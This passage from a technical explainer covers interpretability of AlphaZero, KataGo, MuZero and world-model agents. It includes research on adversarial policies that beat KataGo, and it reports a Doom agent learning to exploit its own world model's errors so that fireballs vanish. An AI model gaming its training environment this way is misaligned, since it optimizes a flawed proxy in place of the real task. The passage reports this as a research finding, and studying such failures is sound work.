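The tree contains the priors and values but not the reasons for them. A reader can see that the search chose B because its positions scored 0.4, but a network with millions of weights produced that score. Explaining the move therefore requires explaining the value, which takes the probes and interventions described in the previous section.

The tree also contains nothing below moves that the search never opened. Suppose C wins by force but has a prior of only 0.02. While it has no visits, its score is 0.025·√(ΣN). B's score never falls below 0.4, so the search won't open C until ΣN exceeds 256, and any smaller tree contains no sign of the win. AlphaZero relies heavily on leaving moves out. The paper that introduced it, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions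 per second while Stockfish examined 70 million. An unopened branch therefore reflects the network's low prior for a move and is no evidence that the move is bad.

### Making large trees readable

At 80,000 positions per second, a one-minute search produces almost five million positions, too many for a person to read. Baier and Kaisers (2021), in *Explainable search*, proposed a research programme to address this. They observed that search-based agents cannot explain, summarize or visualize their plans, and that methods for explaining a single network output do not directly apply to a choice among branching futures. In *Towards explainable MCTS* (2021), they suggested comparing the available moves by their consequences and letting the user ask follow-up questions. Both papers set out goals more than results, and later work has pursued different parts of their programme.

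*Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI* (2024) uses information theory to simplify the tree and computes some of the quantities needed for an explanation during the search, with little overhead. Another approach is to record more data during the search. In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) point out that common add-ons to MCTS produce additional data that can be used in explanations without game-specific knowledge. For instance, an add-on that proves positions won or lost would let an explanation include the fact that a move loses by force, which is more informative than a low average.

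A third approach is to express questions about the tree in a formal language. Statements in computation tree logic describe branching futures by combining "on every line" or "on some line" with "always" or "eventually". A chess player could ask whether White keeps the queen on every line after a given move. A program checks the statement against the recorded branches and turns the result into a sentence.

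*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024) tested this approach on a planner that assigns transport requests to vehicles. Participants compared its written answers with a map and with a drawing of the search tree. They rated the written answers above both for understandability, satisfaction and completeness. The drawing did worse on all four of the study's criteria, although about 60% of the participants had at least a basic understanding of MCTS. Answers to contrastive questions, such as why a vehicle did not get a certain request, did best for sufficient detail. These ratings don't show whether the explanations helped participants predict what the planner would do, since people can be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't.

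The logic also covers only the lines that the search explored. White may keep the queen "on every line" in the tree and still lose it to a reply that the search skipped because the prior gave it a low probability. The vehicle planner's explainer can search further when a question goes beyond the recorded tree, and participants liked these answers best when judging the planner's accuracy. A faithful explanation needs to label the added branches, because the agent had not seen them when it chose. They may show whether the choice was good, but they cannot be part of why the agent made it.

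*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the logic with a language model, and the same caution applies. Experts have to write logical constraints by hand and revise them whenever the problem changes. The language model instead sorts a user's question into one of several types, checks whether the tree contains enough evidence, extends the tree if it doesn't, and writes an answer using visit counts, values and risks. A reader can check the answer's numbers against the tree but can't use the tree to confirm any strategic reason the language model adds.

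### Chess concepts from rejected lines

The tree doesn't show what the network detects in a position, but rejected branches can also help answer that question. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* used them to look for chess ideas in AlphaZero that people have no names for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues published the journal version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

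The method in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* starts with pairs of lines from the same tree. One is the line that the search preferred, and the other is a line that it judged inferior. The researchers ran the network on the positions along both lines and recorded its activations, z⁺ₜ for step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for step t of the inferior one. They then looked for a vector v that satisfies

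v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ

at every step, while keeping the sum of its absolute weights small so that most of them are zero. Suppose the activations were just two numbers, (0.8, 0.3) and then (0.9, 0.1) on the preferred line, and (0.2, 0.3) and then (0.4, 0.5) on the inferior one. The vector (1, 0) would do, because the first number is higher on the preferred line at both steps. Each such vector is a candidate concept. Comparing whole lines, and not just single positions, makes it possible to find plans that unfold over several moves.

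This procedure yields many vectors, including some that merely fit accidents of the sample, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tests whether a concept can be taught. They collected positions that strongly express the concept and trained a student on the final AlphaZero's move choices in them. The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero that had not yet learned to play such positions the same way. To check whether what it learned transferred, they tested it on other positions with the same concept. Most candidate concepts failed this test, which required the student to agree with the final AlphaZero more often than a student trained on unrelated positions did.

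The second filter tests whether a concept is new. The researchers recorded the network's activations in AlphaZero's own games and in human games, then found the directions along which each set of activations varies most. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. "New" here means poorly represented in that collection of human games as AlphaZero's network encodes them, so some player may well have had the idea before.

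The four grandmasters first solved puzzles built from positions that illustrate the remaining concepts. They then studied such positions together with AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved puzzles they had not seen. The researchers scored each answer by whether it matched AlphaZero's choice, and all four grandmasters improved. This is better evidence of usefulness than a satisfaction rating, because the grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in unfamiliar positions. But four people are a very small sample, and without a control group it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from learning specific concepts and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's style of play.

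The study is weaker evidence of faithfulness. A vector that separates preferred from inferior lines shows that the network's activations differ between them, but like a probe's direction, it may correlate with the cause of the preference without being part of it. The grandmasters also saw only positions and moves, not the vector, and the idea each formed of what these had in common may not match what the network computes.

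### KataGo's win estimates before a loss

KataGo, a free AlphaZero-style Go program, shows how wrong a faithful trace can be. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of each other's stones by completely surrounding them. KataGo plays far above human level, and many professionals use its win estimates to analyze their games.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could not read the weights of KataGo's network, but it could query the network, and it did so during its own search to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a KataGo that ran 4,096 simulations per move. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones,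 then surrounding and capturing the ring. It otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. In some games it fluctuated wildly before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed much more gradually and were less confident.

Those win estimates are faithful because they come from the same values that steered the search. KataGo left its ring undefended because those values did not reflect the danger. But the estimates are badly wrong about the game. The search applies the rules correctly, so the error must come from the network. Similarly, if the 0.4 for B in the worked example were false, the visit counts would still favor B and the arithmetic would still be correct. A reader could not tell from the tree that 0.4 was false,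 and a professional who trusted KataGo's display would make the same mistake as KataGo.

More search helps KataGo only a little. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo ran a million simulations per move and 72% of 50 when it ran ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. One possible reason is that the prior discourages the branch containing the capture. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work by the same group, suggested something similar and proposed a closer look at where the network and the search go wrong. Recorded trees could help to show whether the prior or the value estimates cause the error. TheCAUSE is the prior if the capturing moves are missing from the tree just before the capture, and the value estimates if those moves are present but the resulting positions still look good for KataGo.

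To find out why the network misjudges rings, Wang and colleagues had to examine its activations. They compared two positions that differ by a single stone, which determines whether the ring is closed. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (grids of activations, with one number for each point on the board) differed sharply. Training against the attack changed the same channels in a similar way. These results show roughly where the problem is, but they don't explain what the channels compute.

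People can learn the weakness more easily than KataGo can. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then used the same strategy without a computer's help, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. The rule that KataGo fails to detect danger to a large ring predicted its behavior in these games much better than its win estimates did.

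### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions with rings under attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each defended system.

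| Defended program | Successful attack | Program's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
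| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that the 65% win rate in the first row fell to 27% when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move, and that the new attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of games at 4,096 simulations. Stopping a known attack was also fairly easy. But the repaired programs did not learn to defend against ring attacks in general. People see the new variants as nearly the same trick and can defend against all of them about equally easily, whereas each variant was new to the networks.

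In a different attack, the "gift," KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, expecting to take one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, and a group that had seemed dead comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a more likely cause of the weakness than the use of convolutional networks, since the transformer was vulnerable to the same attack. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails for large groups. In self-play, a program only faces opponents that share its weaknesses, so it gets little practice against opponents that exploit them. Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer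 or some other design would resist the attack, and they propose training against a wider variety of attackers.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. Whether later networks would resist a newly trained attacker is an open question, and a later network's high estimate of its chance of winning would not be enough to show that it could.

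## What MuZero's learned model keeps and discards

Each new node in MuZero's search tree is a vector that a neural network computes, rather than a board position that follows from the game's rules. MuZero's training affects what these vectors contain, and therefore what a reader can learn from the tree.

### Three networks and their loss

MuZero's encoder is called the representation network, h. Its dynamics network g computes a reward along with the next latent state, and its prediction network f turns a latent state into a policy and a value:

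s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

Here k counts steps inside the model. An encoded state is the output of h, and an unrolled state is the output of g after one or more steps. Every node below the root of the search tree is an unrolled state.

To train the networks, Schrittwieser and colleagues took stretches of recorded games, encoded the first position of each, and applied g to the actions the agent had really taken, for K = 5 steps. They adjusted all three networks together to reduce

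loss = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs from k = 0 to K. The reward term compares the predicted reward with u, the reward the game gave. The value term compares the predicted value with z. In a board game, z is the final result. In Atari, it is the rewards of the next few steps plus the search's own estimate of what follows. The policy term compares the predicted policy with π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The last term keeps the weights θ small.

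No term in the loss compares sᵏ with a board or a screen, or even with h(o₁, …, oₜ₊ₖ), the latent state that the encoder would compute from the real game k steps later. sᵏ can be any vector from which f and g can compute the right rewards, values and policies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts this among MuZero's main lessons because it shows that a model can be useful without predicting pixels.

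The model also has to replace two things that AlphaZero takes from the rules: the list of legal moves and the end of the game. MuZero receives the legal moves only for the current position. Deeper in the tree, nothing blocks illegal moves, and the search avoids them only because the policy network learns to give them low probabilities. The search can also continue after the game is over. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network should keep predicting the same value there.

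### Value equivalence and a flickering lamp

Suppose a version of Pong shows a small lamp in one corner that flickers at random and never affects play. Screens A and B have the same ball, paddles and score, but the lamp is on in A and off in B. Any sequence of actions leads to the same rewards from both screens, so they have the same value, say 0.3. The encoder can map both to the vector (0.5, −0.2), and f can output 0.3 for it, without increasing the loss. If the lamp is on half the time, a decoder trained on this vector with the squared loss would draw the lamp at half brightness.

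The loss allows this merger but does not require it. The encoder could also output (0.5, −0.2, 1) for A and (0.5, −0.2, 0) for B, while f does not depend on the third number. A decoder would then draw the lamp correctly, even though the lamp has no effect on the agent's play.

The model can't safely merge two states just because their values are equal. A ball flying toward the top corner and its mirror image flying toward the bottom may both have a value of 0.3, but moving up saves the point in one case and loses it in the other. The lamp would also matter if it indicated the direction of the next serve, even if that serve were 20 steps away, because the value term covers rewards far beyond the five unrolled steps.

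He and colleagues restate the formal definition of value equivalence, which Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020. It uses the k-step Bellman update, the average reward over k steps under a policy π plus the discounted value v of the state reached:

E[u₁ + γu₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹uₖ + γᵏv(sₖ)]

A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if this quantity is the same in the model as in the real game for every policy and function in those sets. As k goes to infinity, the last term vanishes, so the model must give the true value of every policy in the set. The weakest such condition that guarantees optimal planning covers all deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state.

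A simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the model's value-equivalence error. But MuZero trains only on data from policies the agent has followed, so its model could be value equivalent for those policies and still be wrong about a policy the agent has never tried.

### Latent states of a car in a valley

In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The true state is two numbers, the car's position and velocity. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on this task with latent states of four or eight numbers. They projected the four-number states into three dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

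At the start of training, the latent states of different situations almost overlapped. By the end, they formed a curved and stretched version of the grid of positions and velocities. MuZero had recovered most of the true state without being trained on it. States with low values also lay far from states with high values, even where the true states were neighbors. The paper attributes this to the latent space grouping states by how easily the car can get from one to another. But MountainCar has only one start region and one goal, so states that are close in this sense also have similar values, and the projection can't show whether ease of travel or value organizes the space. Part of the shape also comes from the network rescaling every latent vector so that its smallest number is 0 and its largest is 1.

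The researchers then plotted a successful run in latent space in two ways. They encoded every real state along the run for one path, and encoded only the first state and unrolled the rest with g for the other. The paths would coincide if the model met Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's condition for full accuracy, given earlier. Instead, the unrolled path ran through a completely different region, and did so in repeated experiments. Projection can't separate paths that coincide in latent space, so the divergence is not an artifact of the plot.

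This gap need not harm play, because f can learn to compute correct values in both regions. But it is a problem for interpretation, because a probe or decoder fitted to encoded states may give meaningless results on unrolled states, which make up almost all the nodes of a search tree.

To close the gap, de Vries and colleagues tried two regularizers, extra loss terms that restrict what the network can learn. The contrastive regularizer adds

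Σₖ ‖h(o₁, …, oₜ₊ₖ) − sᵏ‖²

which pulls each unrolled state toward the encoded state for the same moment. They blocked this error signal from changing h, so that only the dynamics network would move. The decoding regularizer trains a decoder to reconstruct the real state from each unrolled state.

Both regularizers sped up learning in MountainCar, and the contrastive one helped more, but all versions eventually reached the same performance. Neither helped consistently in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Ordinary MuZero solved that task in about 75% of runs, while AlphaZero, which has a perfect model, always solved it. The paper suggests that regularizers help most when rewards are rare, as in MountainCar, because rare rewards provide little information for shaping the latent space.

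In a further test on MountainCar, the agents saw the true state only every N steps and relied on unrolled states in between. All of them solved the task with 10 steps between observations, although training had unrolled the model for only three. One contrastive agent succeeded even with 200. Each version was run only once, but the results suggest that agents can choose good actions from states unrolled well beyond the training depth.

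### Value errors away from the agent's own policy

He and colleagues measured directly how close MuZero comes to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and 20 on Atari's Breakout. For a sequence of H actions, they defined the value prediction error as

|Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹(uₜ₊ₖ − rᵏ)|

where k runs from 1 to H. This is the gap between the discounted rewards that the real game gives and those that the model predicts. In Cart Pole, the agent earns one point for every step the pole stays up. If a sequence of five actions drops the pole after three steps but the model predicts that it stays up for all five, the error without discounting is 5 − 3 = 2.

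They calculated the error for a whole policy by averaging the differences over the action sequences that the policy would choose, then taking the absolute value. Overestimates for some sequences can therefore offset underestimates for others. The measure omits the value output of f, so it tests how well the model predicts rewards along a path. It would reveal little in a board game that gives no reward until the end.

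Even for the policy that had collected the training data, the error rose steadily with the horizon. It was close to zero at the shortest horizons and largest at the longest tested, which was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. Training had unrolled the models to these same depths, so the errors can't be due only to unrolling them further than in training.

For the next test, the researchers listed every possible action sequence of eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. They also used models saved at one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later,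 better policies. This limits how far planning can improve an agent, because planning can't identify a good strategy if the model predicts poor rewards for it.

In their last experiments, He and colleagues isolated the learned model's contribution to search by removing the value network and scoring new nodes by random play inside the model. They also compared the usual policy prior with a uniform one, which gives every action the same initial probability. With the uniform prior, search in the learned model worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though much worse than search in the real game, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the usual prior, search in the learned model beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search in the real game did. In Breakout it never did better than the policy network.

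In MuZero, the prior thus directs the search toward promising moves and also keeps it among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. He and colleagues confirmed this in Cart Pole, where the paths explored with the usual prior had smaller value errors than those explored with a uniform prior. Someone reading a MuZero tree should therefore be more skeptical of a branch whose first move has a low prior.

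### Decoded boards and screens

Value errors measure how wrong the model is but don't show what its states contain. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder on five games: Go on a 9 × 9 board, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. In Gomoku, two players place stones on a 15 × 15 board, and the first to get five in a row wins. They encoded positions, unrolled them for 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps along the moves actually played, and compared the decoded pictures with the real ones.

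In the board games, the decoded stones were accurate for the first few steps and became blurry by step 20. Gomoku's pictures contained some false, blurry stones even before unrolling, which the paper attributes to the larger board. The Atari pictures were worse and deteriorated faster, especially for small moving objects. The ball in Pong blurred, as did Pacman and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman, and the scores in all three Atari games became hard to read.

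In projections of whole games, the decoded states for Go and Gomoku followed the real game even when the researchers encoded only the opening position and unrolled everything after it. In the Atari games, the decoded states stayed on course for five steps, the depth used in training, but drifted away over longer stretches. Errors were also larger on positions from early in training, which the final agent no longer encountered. In Pong, errors in predicted rewards spiked at regular intervals because the model predicted points at slightly the wrong moment.

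When an object is missing from a decoded picture, the decoder may have failed to draw it, as probably happened in Breakout. The ball was missing from some pictures even at step 0, yet the agent averaged about 359 points, which would hardly be possible without tracking the ball. The decoder's loss covers thousands of pixels, so leaving out an object a few pixels wide barely increases it.

The agents' networks were also much smaller than the original MuZero's, with two or three residual blocks (the repeated units of this kind of network) instead of 16, and larger models may drift less. The agents trained for 60,000 steps instead of a million.

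### Whether the decoder changes what MuZero learns

Guei and colleagues compared the agents with others trained without a decoder. The board-game figures are Elo ratings, on a scale where the agent without a decoder is rated 1,000, and the Atari figures are average game scores.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go, 9 × 9 | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 |
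| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

A player with a lead of 89 Elo points wins about five games in eight. The differences go in both directions and are probably mostly noise. When the researchers varied the weights of the extra losses in Go, ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 without a clear trend. They concluded that the decoder does not significantly affect playing strength.

But value equivalence allows two agents to play equally well with different latent states, as the two ways of encoding the lamp show. Here the decoder's loss also trained the rest of the network, so it encouraged the encoder to store visual detail. In Breakout, the pictures were mostly wrong when this loss had a low weight and much better at the chosen weight of 25. Adding a consistency loss, which aligns unrolled states with encoded ones, made them clearer still. The quality of the Atari pictures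 therefore partly reflects these two losses. The Atari agents "without decoder" also kept the consistency loss, so only the board-game comparison includes ordinary MuZero.

There is also direct evidence that a decoder can improve the model. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) added a similar loss to MuZero in five tasks. Final scores barely changed overall, but in four of the tasks scores began to rise sooner. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a double pendulum, one variant that had earned no reward began to earn some. The researchers concluded that the model was impoverished without the added loss.

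Guei's decoded pictures show what a MuZero-like agent can represent while playing about as well as ordinary MuZero, but they are weaker evidence about what ordinary MuZero keeps. Training a separate decoder on the encoded and unrolled states of a frozen ordinary agent would provide more direct evidence.

### How search copes with an inaccurate model

Guei and colleagues also decoded a Gomoku search tree. The decoded boards were accurate at nodes for possible positions but blurry at nodes that followed an illegal move, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, or lay beyond the end of the game. On one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the value still favored Black. Across 500 games, values stayed accurate for about 10 steps past the end. The impossible nodes therefore did little harm, although they made up a growing share of the tree as the game neared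 its end or the search got larger.

A move's score in the tree is the mean of many values, so some of the model's errors can cancel. Errors of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2 at four nodes average to zero, but if all four values are 0.2 too high, their mean is too. To see whether the errors cancelled, the researchers averaged values over 1, 15 and 30 successive states. Averaging reduced the error considerably in Go. It made no difference in Pong, which suggests a steady bias, though that bias stayed within narrow limits.

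They describe this as planning that corrects the model's inaccuracies, and argue that search still converges on the best move if the average error shrinks to zero. The evidence supports a narrower claim. The measured states came from games the agent had played, where He and colleagues found models to be most accurate, but search also explores moves the agent seldom plays. The reference values came from applying the same network to encoded states. If that network misjudged the real position, as KataGo's did with rings of stones, the measure would not detect the mistake, and averaging might not remove it.

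Larger searches rely more on the learned model. Guei and colleagues found that Go and Gomoku agents kept getting stronger with more simulations, Pong agents stayed at the same level, and Breakout and Ms. Pacman agents got worse after thousands of simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues had earlier found a similar difference between Go and Atari. In full-size Go, MuZero performed about as well as AlphaZero's perfect model even when each search took 10 seconds, about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari, scores leveled off at around 100 simulations and then declined slightly.

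The value network can also cause such failures. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the dynamics network with the real game and used breadth-first search, which tries all moves at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy prior. Performance still collapsed. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, trying each of the five actions once and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy network alone. Because the real game supplied the next states, the fault must lie in the value network, which is apparently least reliable after moves the agent rarely makes. Experiments by He and colleagues, which removed the value network, found errors in the model for the same kinds of moves. Both the model and the value network may therefore be wrong in a low-prior branch of a MuZero tree.

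### How much the search changes the move

If the policy network would have chosen the same move without search, the search tree explains little about the choice. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero with search as usual, then had the policy network act alone. The table gives the resulting scores, scaled so that 0 is an untrained policy and 100 is full MuZero.

| Task | Score without search when acting |
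|---|---|
| Hero (Atari) | 100.3 |
| Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman | 96.8 |
| Cheetah, running | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 |
| Humanoid, standing up | 87.7 |
| Go, 9 × 9 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | 32.6 |

The median was 90.3. Search mattered much more during training, when it supplied better targets for the policy and more useful games to learn from. In a separate test of the same trained agents that excluded Go, switching search on added 7.4 percentage points. He et al., by contrast, found that search gave a substantial advantage throughout training in their three games. As one explanation for Hamrick's result, they suggest that search can add little when the policy network already plays close to optimally.

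Scores measure only indirectly how often the search changes the move. In Pong, moving the paddle now or a frame later may save the same point, so the search could constantly change the policy network's choice without affecting the score. In Sokoban, one push into a corner can make a puzzle unsolvable, so changing a single move can decide the result. Full MuZero solved 97% of the puzzles, compared with 85% for its policy network alone, but these figures don't show how many moves differed. Researchers could measure that from recorded search trees by counting the positions in which the most visited move was not the one with the highest prior.

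### Reading a tree of latent states

Like AlphaZero's tree, a MuZero tree accurately records the arithmetic behind a move, and a reader can change a number in it and rerun the search formula. But it does not record future positions. If the rules of the game are known, a reader can add the positions by playing a branch's moves on a real board, which exposes illegal moves and play beyond the end of the game. To check the model, the reader can also encode each real position and compare its value with the one in the tree. A large gap means that the dynamics network has drifted. Close agreement would not show that the value network judges the position correctly.

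Suppose that in chess, a move's value falls from 0.4 to −0.3 once MuZero's search tries a certain reply. The search tree lets us say that MuZero avoided the move because its estimate dropped after that reply. A person looking at a real board may see that the reply captures the queen, but that is the person's own explanation for the drop. To attribute it to MuZero, researchers would have to show that the unrolled latent state encodes the queen's loss and that changing this information changes the value.

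## Comparing imagined play with the real game

An agent that practices inside its own world model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, observed this in an agent for the shooting game Doom. In their task, monsters across the room shoot fireballs, and the agent moves left or right to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

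### A Doom agent that exploited its own model

The agent has three parts. An encoder compresses each frame into 64 numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, predicts a probability distribution over the next frame's numbers and whether the agent dies. A controller with 1,088 weights computes the action from the current numbers and the memory. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the first two parts on recordings of random play. They trained the controller entirely on the recurrent network's predictions and ran it in the real game only to test it.

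In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller learned to move so that the monsters never shot in some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this partly to the model's errors, since it got even the number of monsters wrong. They also note that the controller reads the model's memory, which is like seeing the internals of the game engine. DreamerV3's policy reads its model's memory too. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case in *AI Finds A Way* and compare the blind spots of such a model to new laws of physics for the agent.

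To remedy this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the model less predictable. A temperature setting controls how randomly the next frame is drawn from the predicted distribution. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game, where a random player survives 210 steps on average.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in real Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
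| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did, so the controller learned nothing about dodging. At 1.15, fireballs could move more erratically than in real Doom and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason, yet the controller trained at this setting did best in the real game. The setting with the highest score inside the model did worst in the real game, so only tests in the real game could identify the best one.

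### How DreamerV3 learns from imagined play

The Doom agent's model never received new data, but DreamerV3 keeps collecting it from the real game. Lu and colleagues describe its training as a loop in which the policy plays the real game, the world model trains on the recordings and generates imagined play, and the policy trains on that imagined play. If the policy learns a trick that works only in the model, the trick will fail when the policy tries it in the real game, and the model will train on that failure in the next round.

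Each imagined rollout starts from the latent state of a recorded moment, and the policy samples an action at every step. At the end of the rollout, the value function estimates the rewards that would follow. Training then makes an action more likely if its imagined return exceeded the estimated value of the state where the policy took it.

Suppose a Pong state has an estimated value of 0.2, and an imagined rollout that begins with "up" leads to a predicted point ten steps later and no other reward. With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 per step, the return is about 0.97, which is above the estimate, so "up" becomes more likely. The update is the same even if the predicted point depends on a bounce that the real game wouldn't allow.

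### What a video of imagined play shows

DreamerV3's policy trains on predicted latent states, not decoded images, so researchers pass each predicted state through the decoder to watch a rollout. The first version of Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) includes an early example, a demo of imagined car racing in which viewers can override the agent's steering and see the frames the model generates.

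In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) decoded the rollouts of an agent that collects apples from two patches. The agent was trained with DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. A patch yields less the longer the agent stays, and its color darkens as the yield falls. From a single real frame, the agent's model predicted 50 steps, and the decoded frames included both the darkening patch and the layout of the surroundings. Fonseca and colleagues took this as a sign of how accurately the agent can reproduce its world, but they illustrate it with the first and last frames of sample rollouts, which is weak evidence of accuracy. A proper test would play the same actions in the real game and compare the frames one by one. The policy also trained on rollouts of only 15 steps, so most of each 50-step video is past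 the length it trained on.

DreamerV3 generates imagined play only during training. In the real game, it picks each action directly from the current latent state, so even an accurate video of imagined play would not be a trace of a decision. Fonseca and colleagues introduce their study by describing agents that simulate the future before acting, but their own agent draws its actions from a trained policy.

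The world model still influences each move, because it generated the practice games and supplies the latent state that the policy takes as input. In the car-racing task, Ha and Schmidhuber's controller averaged 632 points when it received only the compressed current frame, and 906 when it also received the recurrent network's memory. That memory contains information about what is likely to happen next, and they noted that the controller can use it without rolling out any scenarios.

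A decoded rollout can therefore help explain how a policy developed its habits, provided it resembles the rollouts used in training. It is also only one of many the model could have produced, because DreamerV3 samples part of each predicted state at random.

### Five Pong models under an outside policy

Lu and colleagues asked whether the world models of strong agents could replace the real game. They trained DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM on Pong to scores comparable to the published ones, then froze the world models. TWISTER and STORM use transformers to predict latent states, while Simulus predicts image tokens, as IRIS does.

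In the first test, the same outside policy drove all five models. It had learned to play in real Pong and had no connection to any of the agents. At each step, it received the frame that the model had generated and chose an action, and the model generated the next frame. Over rollouts of 512 steps, every model made visible errors:

- In DreamerV3, the ball disappeared.
- In DIAMOND, the player's paddle disappeared.
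- In TWISTER, the ball and paddle interacted in ways the game doesn't allow.
- In Simulus, the ball reversed direction for no reason.
- In STORM, the paddle failed to respond properly to the actions.

These are examples, and some of the errors occurred in more than one model. Lu and colleagues judged the rollouts by eye and did not measure how often each error occurred.

When the agents' own policies drove the models, the rollouts looked consistent, so someone who watched only those would have missed the failures. The decoders could evidently render a consistent game, which makes them a less likely cause of the failures.

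### New policies trained inside the frozen models

In the second test, Lu and colleagues trained a policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using the agent's usual learning procedure. They then had each policy play 20 games of real Pong, where a score of −21 means losing every point. They repeated the test on the 26 games of Atari100K, a benchmark that limits agents to 100,000 steps of real play per game. They left DIAMOND out because each game would have taken 17 to 18 days on one graphics card.

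| Agent | Pong score of the original policy | Pong score of the new policy | Atari100K games in which the new policy did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 23 of 26 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | Not tested |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 22 of 26 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 22 of 26 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 26 of 26 |

In Pong, the new DreamerV3 and STORM policies were no better than random play, which scores −20.7. DreamerV3's drop is the smallest only because its original policy was already losing.

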